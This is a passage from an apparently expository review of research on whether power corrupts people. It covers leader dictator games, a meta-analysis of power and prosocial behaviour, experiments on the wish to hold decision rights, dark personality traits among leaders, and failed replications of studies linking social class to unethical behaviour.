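Whether an extra option makes a leader more powerful depends on the definition of power. Sturm and Antonakis define power partly as discretion, so on their view more choices mean more power. If power means control over outcomes that other people value, the extra option adds a little power because it lets the leader cut a follower's pay further. But it also offers the leader three times as much money for behaving badly, so a change in behaviour could be a response to opportunity.

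Bendahan and colleagues favour a psychological explanation, which they express as a simple model. Each step beyond what people consider acceptable earns the leader an amount *l* and causes the leader discomfort *c*. The leader keeps going if *l* is larger than *c*. The researchers assume *c* shrinks as power grows, so a powerful leader does things that a weaker one would find too uncomfortable.

However, the results can be explained without *c* shrinking. Suppose that breaking the norm feels as bad as losing $5, however much the leader takes. That leader will turn down an extra $2.80 but accept an extra $8.40, even though power has not changed them. The choices in the second study fit this explanation. Among leaders with one or three followers combined, 25 per cent took the ordinary selfish option when it was the worst available, and 29 per cent took it when there was something worse. Another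 22 per cent took the very selfish option when they could. Most of the increase in selfish choices therefore came from the option that paid more.

Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with the comparison between one follower and three. Each of three followers loses only a third as much as a single follower would, so a leader may feel that the selfish choice does less harm. They point out that this also happens outside the laboratory, where an official who steals from the treasury takes very little from each taxpayer. They suggest a future experiment that keeps the leader's dealings with one follower exactly the same while giving the leader more followers and options elsewhere. If the leader then treated the first follower worse, a bigger prize or a smaller harm could not explain it.

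### Breaking a rule that leaders had endorsed

In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues studied whether leaders would become more selfish over time. They first asked students what a responsible leader should do. About 81 per cent chose the default division, 16 per cent chose the equal one and 3 per cent chose the selfish one. The researchers announced these results to everyone before the game began, so the leaders knew what their peers expected.

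The 168 leaders then played 15 rounds in three stages of five, and each started with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers. In the third, the same leaders also got the very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage.

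| Stage | Leaders who gained power | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| First five rounds, same conditions for all | 20% | 14% |
| Next five, two extra followers for the first group | 25% | 13% |
| Last five, very selfish option for the first group | 39% | 15% |

Having more followers made little difference, and the change was not quite significant (*p* = .06). The clear rise came with the bigger prize, as in Giurge and colleagues' experiment. This is still good evidence that ordinary people will take more from others when they have more discretion and more to gain. The leaders had real money at stake, averaging about $59 each, and a demand effect is unlikely because the announcement encouraged them to behave responsibly.

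Many leaders also broke their own rule. Of those who had said that a responsible leader should not choose the selfish option, 81 per cent of the leaders who gained power chose a selfish option at least once in the last ten rounds, as did 53 per cent of those who never had more than one follower and three options. The extra power made a substantial difference, but most leaders chose selfishly at least once even with a single follower and $1 a round to gain.

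The paper's title gives testosterone equal prominence. Bendahan and colleagues measured it in saliva several weeks before the game, and gaining power increased selfish choices more among leaders with high levels. The interaction had a *p*-value of about .02. Its size on the researchers' standardised scale was 0.44, with an interval from roughly 0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect might be large or very small. The effect is also hard to separate from other differences between men and women, because men's testosterone was on average more than five times as high as women's and the researchers did not assign testosterone levels at random.

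A later study led by Nicole Mead supports a similar conclusion. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, having power made people feel more entitled and more willing to exploit others. The effect appeared mainly in those who wanted power most, whom the researchers identified by their high testosterone. A rise in entitlement would be a change in the person, which the leader games cannot detect. But participants reported these feelings themselves, and the evidence on recall and posture shows how easily self-reports can change without a change in behaviour.

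### Whether power amplifies existing values

If the disinhibition account is right, power should widen the differences that already exist between people.

*Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, 2001) reported this pattern in three studies. The studies compared communal people, who attend to others' needs, with exchange-oriented people, who keep a tally of favours. The theory was that power makes communal people think of responsibility and exchange-oriented people think of their own interests. In one task, which MacLellan describes, participants divided work between themselves and people who were absent. Communal participants took on more of the work, while exchange-oriented participants left more for the others.

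The participants could affect someone else's workload, but the researchers did not vary that control. Instead, they brought power to mind with words in the first study and with cues in the surroundings in the other two. Independent teams have repeatedly failed to replicate the effects of subtle cues like these, so the researchers' own three studies are not enough to establish the results.

DeCelles, DeRue, Margolis and Ceranic (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, reached a similar conclusion about moral identity, or how central being moral is to a person's sense of self. Bendahan and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that people with a weak moral identity were more likely to serve themselves when they had power. *Ranking Low, Feeling High*, a paper on fairness at work, cites both findings as evidence that power is a catalyst for motives people already have, and extends the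 idea from personality to circumstances. In a survey of 187 pairs of employees and supervisors, and in a later experiment, fair decision-making was most strongly linked to helpful behaviour among low-ranking people who felt powerful.

The leader games, which used real money, did not show this kind of amplification. Leaders who had scored high on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at the start, but they did not resist the effects of extra power any better than less honest leaders. Leaders who had behaved selfishly in an earlier game were more selfish from the beginning, and the researchers found no sign that power widened that gap either. On this evidence, character affected how selfish leaders were at first, and power or temptation made them more selfish whatever their character.

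But with only 168 leaders, this test could easily have missed a real difference. To see whether power affects honest people less than dishonest ones, researchers have to estimate its effect in each group and subtract one from the other. If the groups are the same size, the standard error of that difference is twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall effect, and detecting one half as large takes about sixteen times as many.

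The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt the positive findings. Small studies that detect an interaction tend to overestimate it, and researchers who have measured several traits can choose which one to report. Preregistration would prevent such selective reporting, but it was rare in psychology when the 2001 and 2012 papers came out. The idea that power amplifies people's existing values is plausible but not well established. It still seems to lack a large preregistered test in which researchers measure people's values first and then randomly give some of them real control.

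### What 106 results add up to

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that temporarily raised or lowered people's power and measured prosocial behaviour, such as donating, helping and cooperating. It covers 48 papers, 106 effects and 14,871 people. About a third of the effects came from unpublished work, mostly by researchers in China. Including unpublished work helps guard against publication bias.

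Overall, power had no significant effect on prosocial behaviour. In the table, a positive *g* means that people with high power were more prosocial than people with low power.

| Group of results | Effects | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned roles | 29 | −0.10 | −0.35 to 0.15 |
| Recall tasks | 66 | −0.03 | −0.23 to 0.17 |
| Word tasks | 9 | −0.22 | −0.63 to 0.19 |
| Behaviour visible to others | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
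| Private behaviour | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| Visibility not specified | 83 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |
| Request stressing benefits to the giver | 11 | 0.72 | 0.33 to 1.12 |
| Request stressing benefits to others | 6 | −0.07 | −0.43 to 0.30 |
| Type of request not specified | 89 | −0.13 | −0.32 to 0.06 |

The analysis found no significant difference between methods of giving people power (*p* = .49), so it offers no evidence that assigned roles reveal effects that recall tasks miss. However, it groups together all assigned roles, from control over real money to a title in an imaginary company. It also compares high power with low power, so even a clear average difference would not show which of the two had changed people's behaviour.

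The studies' results vary too widely for an average near zero to be strong evidence that power does nothing. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the variance of the true effects is about 0.15 within studies and 0.31 between them, for a total of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.68. If the true effects follow a bell curve centred on −0.08, about 34 per cent are above 0.2, about 43 per cent are below −0.2, and fewer than a quarter are in between. On these figures, power often noticeably changes how people treat others, but the direction depends on the circumstances.

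Visibility seems to matter more than any other circumstance. People with power were much more generous when others could see them and apparently less generous when nobody could. If this is right, publicity would be an easy way to improve the conduct of people in authority, and they would behave at their worst in laboratory studies that guarantee anonymity. It would also fit the opportunity account, since bad behaviour in private carries little risk.

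The data behind this comparison have serious problems. Zhu and colleagues publish a table of all 106 effects with their intervals, but 22 of the estimates fall outside their own intervals. In 21 of these cases, the problem is the sign. For example, one estimate is −0.74, but its interval runs from 0.32 to 1.15.

This may be a harmless mistake. The researchers might have reversed the signs of some estimates so that negative numbers always meant less prosocial behaviour, and forgotten to reverse the intervals to match. But if the intervals are right and the estimates are wrong, some conclusions would change. Five of the 13 private effects have this problem. The simple average of the 13 printed estimates is −0.41, close to the published −0.37, but reversing the five doubtful signs would change it to +0.14.

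The ten visible effects are consistent in sign, but they come from only four sources, and two of those seem to describe the same pair of experiments. An unpublished work by Yang Chi and a paper by Yang and colleagues both list one experiment with 30 people per group and another with 45, with identical percentages of women. Some of the effects are also suspiciously large. The biggest, at 1.89, is about the size of the average height difference between men and women.

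Half of the effects for visible giving also come from requests that stressed benefits to the giver, so the two strongest patterns in the analysis overlap. Powerful people might have given more because others were watching, because the request appealed to their interests, or both. The results are a good reason to run a large experiment on visibility, but not yet good evidence that power makes people generous in public and stingy in private.

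### Power with and without respect

Managers usually have status as well as power, and Blader and Chen's work, described earlier, suggested that the two affect fairness in opposite ways.

A Medical Xpress article (2011) describes an experiment by Fast, Halevy and Galinsky on people who have power without status, or status without power. Students in a role with power but little status chose the most demeaning tasks for a partner. The researchers argue that low status feels threatening and unpleasant, and that power frees people to act on those feelings. On this view, a resentful official at a counter may be more dangerous than a respected judge, even though the judge controls much more. This is a version of the disinhibition account in which the resentment comes from the job itself.

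A more recent paper reached a more favourable conclusion about power. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) examined acts that could not improve the person's own status, to separate a wish to help from a wish to look good. It concluded that in these situations greater power promoted prosocial behaviour more than greater status did.

This does not necessarily contradict Blader and Chen. Status depends on what other people think, so people who have it may be kind partly to keep it. An experiment in which kindness earns no respect removes one of their main reasons to help. High-status people might therefore do less good than powerful people in that setting, but more in daily life, where kindness usually does earn respect. The outcomes also differ, because treating people fairly is not the same as helping them. A powerful person can do one subordinate a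 generous favour and still divide work unfairly among the rest.

The 2025 result is evidence against the claim that power reliably makes people selfish. But it is somewhat at odds with the negative average effect for private behaviour in Zhu and colleagues' meta-analysis, and neither finding is secure enough to justify dismissing the other.

### Feeling responsible for subordinates

Power may sometimes make people behave better, because having people depend on you can make you feel responsible for them. Tost and Johnson (2019) studied this possibility. One of their experiments, which Zhu and colleagues include, compared an assigned role with a recall task. The role increased prosocial behaviour by 0.40 (interval 0.06 to 0.73), while recall had an effect of 0.06 (interval −0.28 to 0.39).

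That is what we would expect if responsibility comes from having actual subordinates, since a person who remembers being in charge has nobody to look after. If so, the recall studies left out one of the main things that restrain people in power. But the intervals overlap a great deal, and a gap of 0.34 between two estimates this uncertain could easily be due to chance.

An earlier experiment by Overbeck and Park (2001) also found that people with power could be attentive to those below them. MacLellan describes how participants played either professors or students and exchanged emails about a meeting. The professors later remembered more details of the exchange than the students did. They may have felt more responsible for how it went, or they may have been acting the part, since professors are expected to look after students.

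Giurge and colleagues make a similar objection to much of the research on responsibility. They argue that the experiments invite demand effects, and that surveys cannot show whether power makes people responsible or responsible people get power. In their own work and that of Bendahan and colleagues, followers depended completely on their leaders, and many leaders still took the followers' money. But those leaders did not know who their followers were, had no duties towards them and would never need their cooperation. A shift manager who will work with the same staff tomorrow has more reason to feel responsible.

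People may feel some sympathy for someone who depends on them completely. Giurge and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Handgraaf and others in which people acted more selfishly as their power grew, but less strongly so when the other person was entirely powerless. If that finding is sound, the leader games could understate how selfishly people treat subordinates who have a little power to resist.

How powerful people treat others also depends on whom they feel responsible to. According to Giurge and colleagues, Overbeck and Park's work shows that leaders with conflicting responsibilities tend to put the organisation ahead of their subordinates. A manager may cut staff pay out of a strong sense of duty to the company. David Jaffe appealed to a similar sense of duty when he urged a reluctant guard in the Stanford prison experiment to be tough for the sake of prison reform.

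## Evidence on who wants power and who gets it

In the experiments on real control, a lottery decided who would lead. Outside the laboratory, people seek power by applying for jobs or standing for election, so selection may matter too. Selection can explain leaders' bad conduct only if the people who want power more than others are also more willing to abuse it and reasonably good at getting it. Economists have mostly studied who wants power and psychologists who gets it, usually in different groups of people.

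### Power as a means and power as an end

*Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) starts from a 1938 passage by the philosopher Bertrand Russell that describes two kinds of politician. One enters politics to get certain laws passed, while the other wants personal success and adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring it.

Cutting a post's salary and perks should put off people who want it for the money, but not people who would do it at a loss because they enjoy deciding things for others. According to Sturm and Antonakis, Plato thought that people who seek power for its own sake would be easily corrupted.

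Everyday behaviour rarely separates the two motives. A minister who clings to office may like the policies, the pay or making the decisions, and political office often brings all three. Economists have therefore designed games in which keeping control of a decision costs money, and measured how much people give up to keep it.

### Paying to keep a decision

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, paired students in Zurich as "principals" and "agents" for ten rounds. In each round, the pair had to pick one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid both players 10 points. The rest lay face down, and 33 of them paid nothing. Of the remaining two, one was the principal's favourite, worth 40 points to the principal, and the other was the agent's favourite, worth 40 points to the agent. A round went as follows:

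1. The principal kept the right to pick the card or gave it to the agent for that round.
2. Both players privately chose an effort from 0 to 100, which was their percentage chance of learning what every card paid. Effort cost 25 × (effort/100)² points.
3. The player without the right recommended a card.
4. The player with the right picked one.

Players with the right to choose nearly always picked their own favourite when they knew the cards. When they didn't, they nearly always followed the recommendation, because a blind guess would probably pay nothing.

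In one version of the game, the agent's favourite card still gave the principal 35 points. The table shows what should happen in that version if both players simply maximise their expected points.

| | Principal keeps control | Agent gets control |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's effort | 45 | 25 |
| Agent's effort | 35 | 55 |
| Chance of principal's favourite (40 points to principal) | 45% | 11% |
| Chance of agent's favourite (35 points to principal) | 19% | 55% |
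| Chance of face-up card (10 points to principal) | 36% | 34% |
| Cost of principal's effort | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Principal's expected points | 23.3 | 25.6 |

Principals who kept control gave up 2.3 points, or about 9 per cent. Their agents lost 2.9 points, so concern for the agent was no reason to keep it. In the versions where handing over control was profitable, principals did so only about 40 per cent of the time. They had not underestimated the agents, since handing over control would still have been profitable in a clear majority of cases given what they expected the agents to do.

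Principals may have kept control because they feared regret, as Fehr and colleagues suggest, rather than because they liked power. A principal who hands over control, learns the cards and then watches the agent pick the other favourite can see what keeping control would have earned. Principals who had been overruled in this way were less likely to hand over in the next round than principals who had earned the same amount without learning the cards. Principals also handed over more often in a version where nobody could overrule them, even though handing over was less profitable there. Regret could also explain why between 30 and 50 per cent of players without control made no effort, since a player who never learns the cards has less to regret.

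*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) separates the value of control from the value of the gamble that comes with it. Participants acting as principals chose between keeping a decision and handing it to an agent, and they had to state the lowest effort from the agent at which they would hand it over. The rules rewarded an honest answer. At that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up must be equally attractive to the principal, and each amounts to a gamble with known chances and known payoffs for both players. The researchers later presented the same two gambles with no decision attached and asked what sure sum the principal would accept in place of each.

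Suppose a principal in the game treated keeping control and handing it over as equally good, but would swap the gamble that came with control for 150 points and the gamble that came with handing over for 175. Control itself must then have been worth the 25-point difference, a premium of about 17 per cent. These sums are invented, but the average premium in the experiment was about the same, and a large majority of participants put a positive value on control. Attitudes to risk cannot easily explain the premium, because the same person valued both gambles. Nor can concern for the agent, because both gambles included the agent's payoffs.

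The premium could still have arisen because principals enjoyed deciding what the agent got or because they disliked having the agent decide for them. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not distinguish these explanations. A doctoral thesis, *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), supports the second, that people want freedom from others' control. It found that people who valued decision rights more also had a stronger preference for self-determination and, when they stood to lose money, for being left alone.

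### Paying to decide for someone else

*Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2019) used a game designed to isolate the wish to control others, in which nobody could interfere with the decision-maker. Each of 288 American undergraduates could accept $12.30 for themselves and $12.30 for an anonymous partner, or pay up to $2 to set the partner's payment anywhere between nothing and $16.30. About 64 per cent paid at least once.

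Some of them may have wanted a particular result. A student who pays $1 to raise a stranger's payment to $16.30 could be generous and have no interest in power. So in the second part, each student saw the outcomes they had bought again, this time as fixed packages. This student would choose between $11.30 for themselves with $16.30 for the stranger, and $12.30 each. Students who had paid for the pleasure of choosing, rather than for the result, should now turn the package down. Students turned down 55 per cent of the outcomes they had paid for in the first part.

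Pikulina and Tergiman then classified the 178 students whose choices responded consistently to price. About 48 per cent would not pay in either part. Another 27.5 per cent would pay up to $1.08 on average to choose, but nothing to get the same result without choosing. Including students who also cared about the result, about a third of the group liked power for its own sake.

Students who paid only to be the one choosing gave their partners $9.91 on average, $2.39 less than the partners would have received if nobody had paid. Students who cared about results gave $16.04. But the amounts given by the first group varied widely, even between rounds for the same student, which looks more like indifference than malice.

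Variants of the game rule out some other explanations. When the partner was a charity, almost nobody paid merely to choose, although the range of amounts was the same, so students were not paying because of a general liking for options. Almost nobody paid when a computer would draw the partner's payment at random either, which shows that students wanted to make the decision themselves, not merely to affect someone.

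Shame may explain some of the reversals. A student who cut a stranger's pay on a whim might reconsider after seeing the result next to an equal split. Students abandoned 72 per cent of the outcomes that left the partner with less than the student had, compared with 23 per cent of the outcomes that gave the partner more than the student gave up. However, shame cannot explain why the power-lovers also abandoned their generous choices.

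Gomez-Martinez and Herz avoid this problem because their participants never have to reconsider a result they bought. Each participant first chooses repeatedly between two ways to pay two strangers. One always gives each stranger 2,000 points. The other gives 3,000 points to one stranger and an amount to the other that changes each round, until the researchers find two divisions that the participant thinks are equally good. The participant then says how much they would pay to pick between those divisions for two new strangers, instead of letting someone else pick. Since the participant finds either result fine and their own pay does not depend on it, any amount they offer is for making the choice themselves.

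Of 1,514 people in six countries, 41.4 per cent would pay to keep the choice, 39.8 per cent would pay nothing and 18.8 per cent would pay to avoid it. Pikulina and Tergiman had found only one student with a clear aversion to power, but they had tested only one payment for choosing, 25 cents. If the first step was wrong about which divisions a participant found equally good, choosing between them had some practical value to the participant and the estimates are too high. Any such error was probably small, because the average payment fell only from 49.9 to 43.9 points when the researchers included only the 1,005 people whose earlier choices were perfectly consistent.

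This is a successful conceptual replication in a much broader sample, and the average was positive in all six countries. But the stakes were tiny. People who would pay to keep the choice offered an average of 163.5 points (about 14 pence), or 8.2 per cent of their 2,000-point payment. Nobody knows whether such people would give up a comfortable salary or a quiet life. It is also unclear which part of deciding they enjoy. *Allure of Power* (2025), a follow-up to the Power Game, tries to separate the appeal of distributing money from the appeal of having discretion and of being recognised as the one who decides.

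People who would pay more for power also cared less about equality when dividing money between strangers, thought better of army rule and of leaders who ignore parliament, and thought less well of democracy. These links remained after adjustment for income, education and personality, although some became weaker after further adjustment for views on equality. They are the best experimental evidence that people who want power for its own sake might use it differently. But approving of army rule is very different from abusing a subordinate, and the study did not follow anyone into a position of authority.

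### Personality before a career and power after it

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) tested whether nasty people have an advantage in gaining power in two preregistered studies, published as *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*. Participants answered personality questionnaires as undergraduates or business students, before their careers began. About 14 years later, the researchers found out how much power they had in their organisations.

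The timing is the main strength of this design, because a manager's job at 35 cannot have affected a questionnaire from age 21.

Disagreeable people gained no more power than agreeable ones, while extraverted people gained more. The researchers looked for exceptions by gender, ethnicity and how cutthroat the workplace was, and found none. The first study had 457 participants, enough to estimate a correlation to within about 0.09, so a large advantage for disagreeable people would probably have shown up.

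Anderson and colleagues then examined how people behaved at work, partly by asking their coworkers. Disagreeable people bullied and intimidated others more, which went with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which went with having less. These two associations roughly cancelled out.

This explanation is less certain than the main finding. The researchers measured behaviour at work at about the same time as power, so authority may have made people more aggressive, as the change and disinhibition accounts predict, rather than aggression helping them gain authority.

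The main finding is evidence against the claim that ruthlessness helps people gain power, but it is not very reassuring, because if disagreeableness makes no difference, organisations promote disagreeable people as often as anyone else. Particular jobs may still attract them, as the advertisement for a prison study did, even if they have no advantage across the whole economy. The participants were graduates with access to good careers, and few of them would have been extreme enough to count as malevolent.

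### Emerging as a leader and leading well

Research on more extreme personalities usually concerns the "dark triad": narcissism (an inflated sense of importance and entitlement), psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsive, antisocial behaviour) and Machiavellianism. Some researchers add sadism. Much of this research is about whether such people become leaders, which is a separate question from whether they lead well.

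In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) pooled the evidence and found that narcissistic people were somewhat more likely to emerge as leaders, with a correlation of about 0.16. Extraversion explained this advantage, which fits Anderson and colleagues' finding that extraverts gain power. Narcissistic leaders rated themselves as more effective, but on average narcissism had almost no relation to how effective their bosses, peers and subordinates judged them to be. Leaders with a moderate amount of narcissism seemed to do best.

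The link between narcissism and emerging as a leader may partly reflect how narcissism is measured. The most widely used measure, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, includes questions about whether people see themselves as good leaders and like having authority over others. Someone who already leads a team has good reason to say yes to these questions.

For psychopathy, the relationships are even weaker. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled 92 samples and found that psychopathy had a correlation of about 0.07 with becoming a leader and about −0.04 with being an effective one. These findings only slightly support the popular idea that psychopaths charm their way to the top and then wreck the company.

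Weak correlations can still matter at the top of a steep hierarchy. The table shows what share of leaders would come from the 2 per cent of people who score highest on the trait, if both the trait and success in gaining power follow bell curves.

| Correlation between trait and gaining power | Among the most powerful tenth | Among the most powerful 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.07 (as for psychopathy) | 2.7% | 3.7% |
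| 0.16 (as for narcissism) | 3.7% | 7.5% |

On these assumptions, highly narcissistic people would be nearly four times as common among the very powerful as in the population, but would still make up fewer than one in ten of the very powerful. However, the calculation assumes the correlation is the same at every level of power. Much of the evidence on who becomes a leader comes from ordinary workplaces and from students choosing leaders in small groups, and nobody has shown that the correlation holds for heads of government.

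### Are malevolent people over-represented in high office?

The most cited evidence that psychopathy is more common among leaders comes from business. In *Corporate Psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) assessed 203 managers and executives whom American companies had chosen for development programmes. Eight of them, or 3.9 per cent, reached the usual threshold for psychopathy. Colleagues tended to rate the high scorers well for communication but poorly for management style and performance, which fits the distinction between becoming a leader and being a good one.

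With only eight cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 8 per cent. The companies had also picked these people as promising, so they were not a random sample of managers. The comparison with the public is also uncertain, because it depends on the measure. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled surveys of the general population and put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5 per cent across all measures but 1.2 per cent on the clinical checklist that Babiak and colleagues used. Psychopathy looks about three times as common among the managers as among the public if the 1.2 per cent figure is used, and about equally common if the 4.5 per cent figure is used. The traits run along a continuum, so any threshold is partly arbitrary.

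Another weakness of questionnaires is that ambitious people have good reason to hide callousness. Miller, Jones and Lynam (2011) found that people have at least some insight into their own psychopathic traits, so anonymous answers are somewhat informative, but applicants for powerful jobs have little reason to answer honestly.

Heads of government rarely take personality tests, so researchers ask experts to rate them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2013) used historians' ratings of 42 American presidents. The presidents appeared more narcissistic than the general public, and the more narcissistic ones had higher overall rankings but also more impeachment resolutions and unethical conduct. The historians knew how each presidency had turned out, which probably influenced their personality ratings. Campaigning for president also requires constant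 self-promotion, so a candidate who is no vainer than most people may look narcissistic.

We can't infer much from this evidence about people who seize a state, who matter most in arguments about takeover based on dark traits. An office worker who bullies colleagues loses their help, and that loss seems to cancel out whatever the bully gains. A ruler who can imprison opponents and buy off generals needs goodwill from far fewer people, and so may lose less and gain more by being ruthless. But the impulsiveness that goes with psychopathy is a handicap in a conspiracy that takes years. Sincere commitment to a cause is no safeguard against abuse of power. Stalin endured repeated arrest and exile for the Bolsheviks long before they had any power to offer him.

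Few people try to seize a state, so the character of those who try could matter more than which traits help them succeed. A study like Anderson and colleagues' cannot test this, because a few hundred graduates will almost certainly include no dictators. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen*, compared experts' ratings of autocrats with their ratings of other political leaders. The experts rated the autocrats as less agreeable and higher on dark traits. Selection would produce this pattern, but the study included few autocrats, and the experts already knew that these men had jailed critics or rigged elections. Even if the ratings are accurate, they describe the men after years in power and cannot show what they were like before.

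## Studies of social class, wealth and generosity

Social class is easier to study than high political office because few people ever run a country, while every country has rich and poor people, whom researchers can identify with a short questionnaire or by the cars they drive. Around 2010, a group of psychologists centred on the University of California, Berkeley, began to argue that people near the top of society care less about others than people near the bottom do. The claim got a great deal of press coverage and seemed to match the findings of experiments on power.

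### From class to power

Social class is a person's rank in wealth, education and occupational prestige. In *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012) argued that people with plenty of money depend less on others, and so pay less attention to them and put their own interests first. The approach-inhibition theory of power rests on similar reasoning, and Dacher Keltner co-wrote both this paper and the one that proposed the theory. Piff and colleagues also cited experiments on power to explain why rich people might care less about what others think of them.

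Wealth differs from control over others, since a person living on a large inheritance may command no one. Money can buy control, as it does for employers and landlords, but Piff and colleagues did not measure whether their better-off participants had control over anyone. Their studies mostly test what happens when people are free from others' influence.

As with rank at work, a link between class and selfishness could be due to selection, because selfish people may be more likely to get rich. Rich parents may also raise their children differently.

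### Seven studies of bad behaviour

In most of the seven studies, participants looked at a picture of a ladder with ten rungs and chose the rung that matched their standing in money, education and jobs. In the driving studies, observers rated each car from 1 to 5 by its make, age and appearance. The *p*-values in the table are approximate and come from the published test statistics.

| Participants | Measure of class | Behaviour | *p* |
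|---|---|---|---|
| 274 drivers at a junction | Car | Cutting in front of other cars | .046 |
| 152 drivers at a pedestrian crossing | Car | Not stopping for a pedestrian | .040 |
| 105 students | Ladder | Saying they would act unethically in imaginary situations | .043 |
| 129 students | Comparison with the richest or poorest people | Taking sweets meant for children | .002 |
| 108 adults online | Ladder | Misleading an imaginary job candidate | .019 |
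| 195 adults online | Ladder | Overstating dice rolls to win a prize | .049 |
| 90 adults online | Ladder | Saying they would steal, take bribes or overcharge at work | .049 |

At the crossing, each step up the five-point scale for cars raised the odds of driving past the pedestrian by about 48 per cent. But only five of the 152 cars were in the lowest category and 13 in the highest.

Only the study with the sweets randomly assigned participants to feel higher or lower in class. Students who compared themselves with people at the bottom of society felt higher in rank and took an average of 1.17 sweets, while those who compared themselves with people at the top took 0.60. Like many recall experiments, it had no neutral group, so thinking about the rich may have made students more restrained. It also changed only how students felt about their rank, not their wealth.

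Five of the seven *p*-values lie between .04 and .05, which is a warning sign. According to Discover, the psychologist Gregory Francis argued in a letter to the journal that seven significant results out of seven were "unbelievable". If each study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, all seven would succeed about 21 per cent of the time. With a 50 per cent chance, which is roughly what a result just under .05 suggests, all seven would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Francis concluded that publication bias had affected the evidence. The original team replied in the same journal that such calculations are unreliable when they rest on the observed results of a few studies. This objection is reasonable, since McShane and colleagues later found much the same problem with estimates of average statistical power, but repeating the studies avoids the dispute.

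### Repeating the studies

Piff and colleagues thought that upper-class people behave worse partly because they approve of greed. In the last of their studies, some participants first listed three benefits of greed. Lower-class participants who did so became as willing to act unethically as upper-class ones.

Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017), in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, repeated this study four times with 941 people in total. They preregistered their methods and consulted the original team. Higher-class people were less willing to act unethically in one replication, and class made no significant difference in the other three. When the researchers pooled their results with the original, they found no sign that the greed task affected lower-class people more than upper-class people. In three of the four replications, listing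 the benefits of greed made participants overall say they would behave worse, although a demand effect could easily explain that.

Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) ran a much larger test with 33,536 people, reported in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*. They repeated 22 studies of class, including the one about the job candidate. Participants in that study imagined filling a post that they knew would end in six months. The candidate wanted a long-term job, and participants said how likely they would be to hide the end date. The original researchers had the chance to review the replication plans. The figures below can be read roughly as correlations with higher class.

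| Outcome | United States | France | Switzerland | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to mislead the candidate | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Feeling entitled to more than others | 0.25 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| Narcissism | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

In the original study, the correlation between class and misleading the candidate was about 0.23. In the replications it was slightly negative everywhere, and significantly so in every country but Switzerland. The replications rule out anything close to the original effect, but differences of 0.03 are too small to support the claim that rich people are more honest, especially since the lie was hypothetical.

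The other two rows fit the original theory better. In most of the countries, higher-class people felt more entitled and scored higher on narcissism. Piff and colleagues had suggested that entitlement might lead rich people to behave badly, but in the United States, France and India the group that felt more entitled was slightly less willing to deceive someone. As with posture, a difference in how people saw themselves did not lead to the expected difference in how they said they would act.

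### Back to the road

The driving studies have an advantage over questionnaires because drivers do not know they are being studied. Greitemeyer (2023), in *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior*, repeated the crossing study with 374 drivers in a small Austrian city, using a car-rating scheme supplied by Piff. About 19 per cent failed to stop, and the status of the car made no significant difference. Each step up the scale was associated with about 11 per cent higher odds of not stopping, with an interval from 18 per cent lower to 48 per cent higher. The top of that interval is almost exactly the original estimate, so this study alone does not refute it.

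In a second study, in Innsbruck, a pedestrian waited to cross a road where there was no marked crossing, so stopping was a courtesy. Of 365 drivers, 48 per cent stopped, and the car's status again made almost no difference. One weakness is that the pedestrian rated the cars' status herself.

In *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023) repeated both original driving studies, with preregistration, and found no evidence that drivers of expensive cars behaved worse. However, Greitemeyer lists three earlier replications that supported the original finding, so the evidence on driving is more mixed than the evidence on lying. Driving behavior is also weaker evidence about character, because a fine costs a rich driver a smaller share of their income, and an expensive car may belong to someone who has spent most of their money on it.

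### Who gives to charity

Piff and colleagues cited survey data showing that richer American households gave a smaller share of their income to charity. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, examined much larger sets of survey data and reached the opposite conclusion. According to a later paper on the same dispute, *Does economic inequality moderate the effect of class on prosocial behavior?*, they found that higher-class people gave a larger percentage of their income and were more likely to volunteer.

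The result depends on whether the analysis includes people who give nothing. Suppose that two in ten poor households give 5 per cent of their income and the rest give nothing, while eight in ten rich households give 2 per cent. Poor donors give a much larger share than rich donors, but averaged across all households, the poor give 1 per cent and the rich give 1.6 per cent. In the real data, too, the share given rose steadily with income once Korndörfer and colleagues counted people who gave nothing, according to *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke, 2026).

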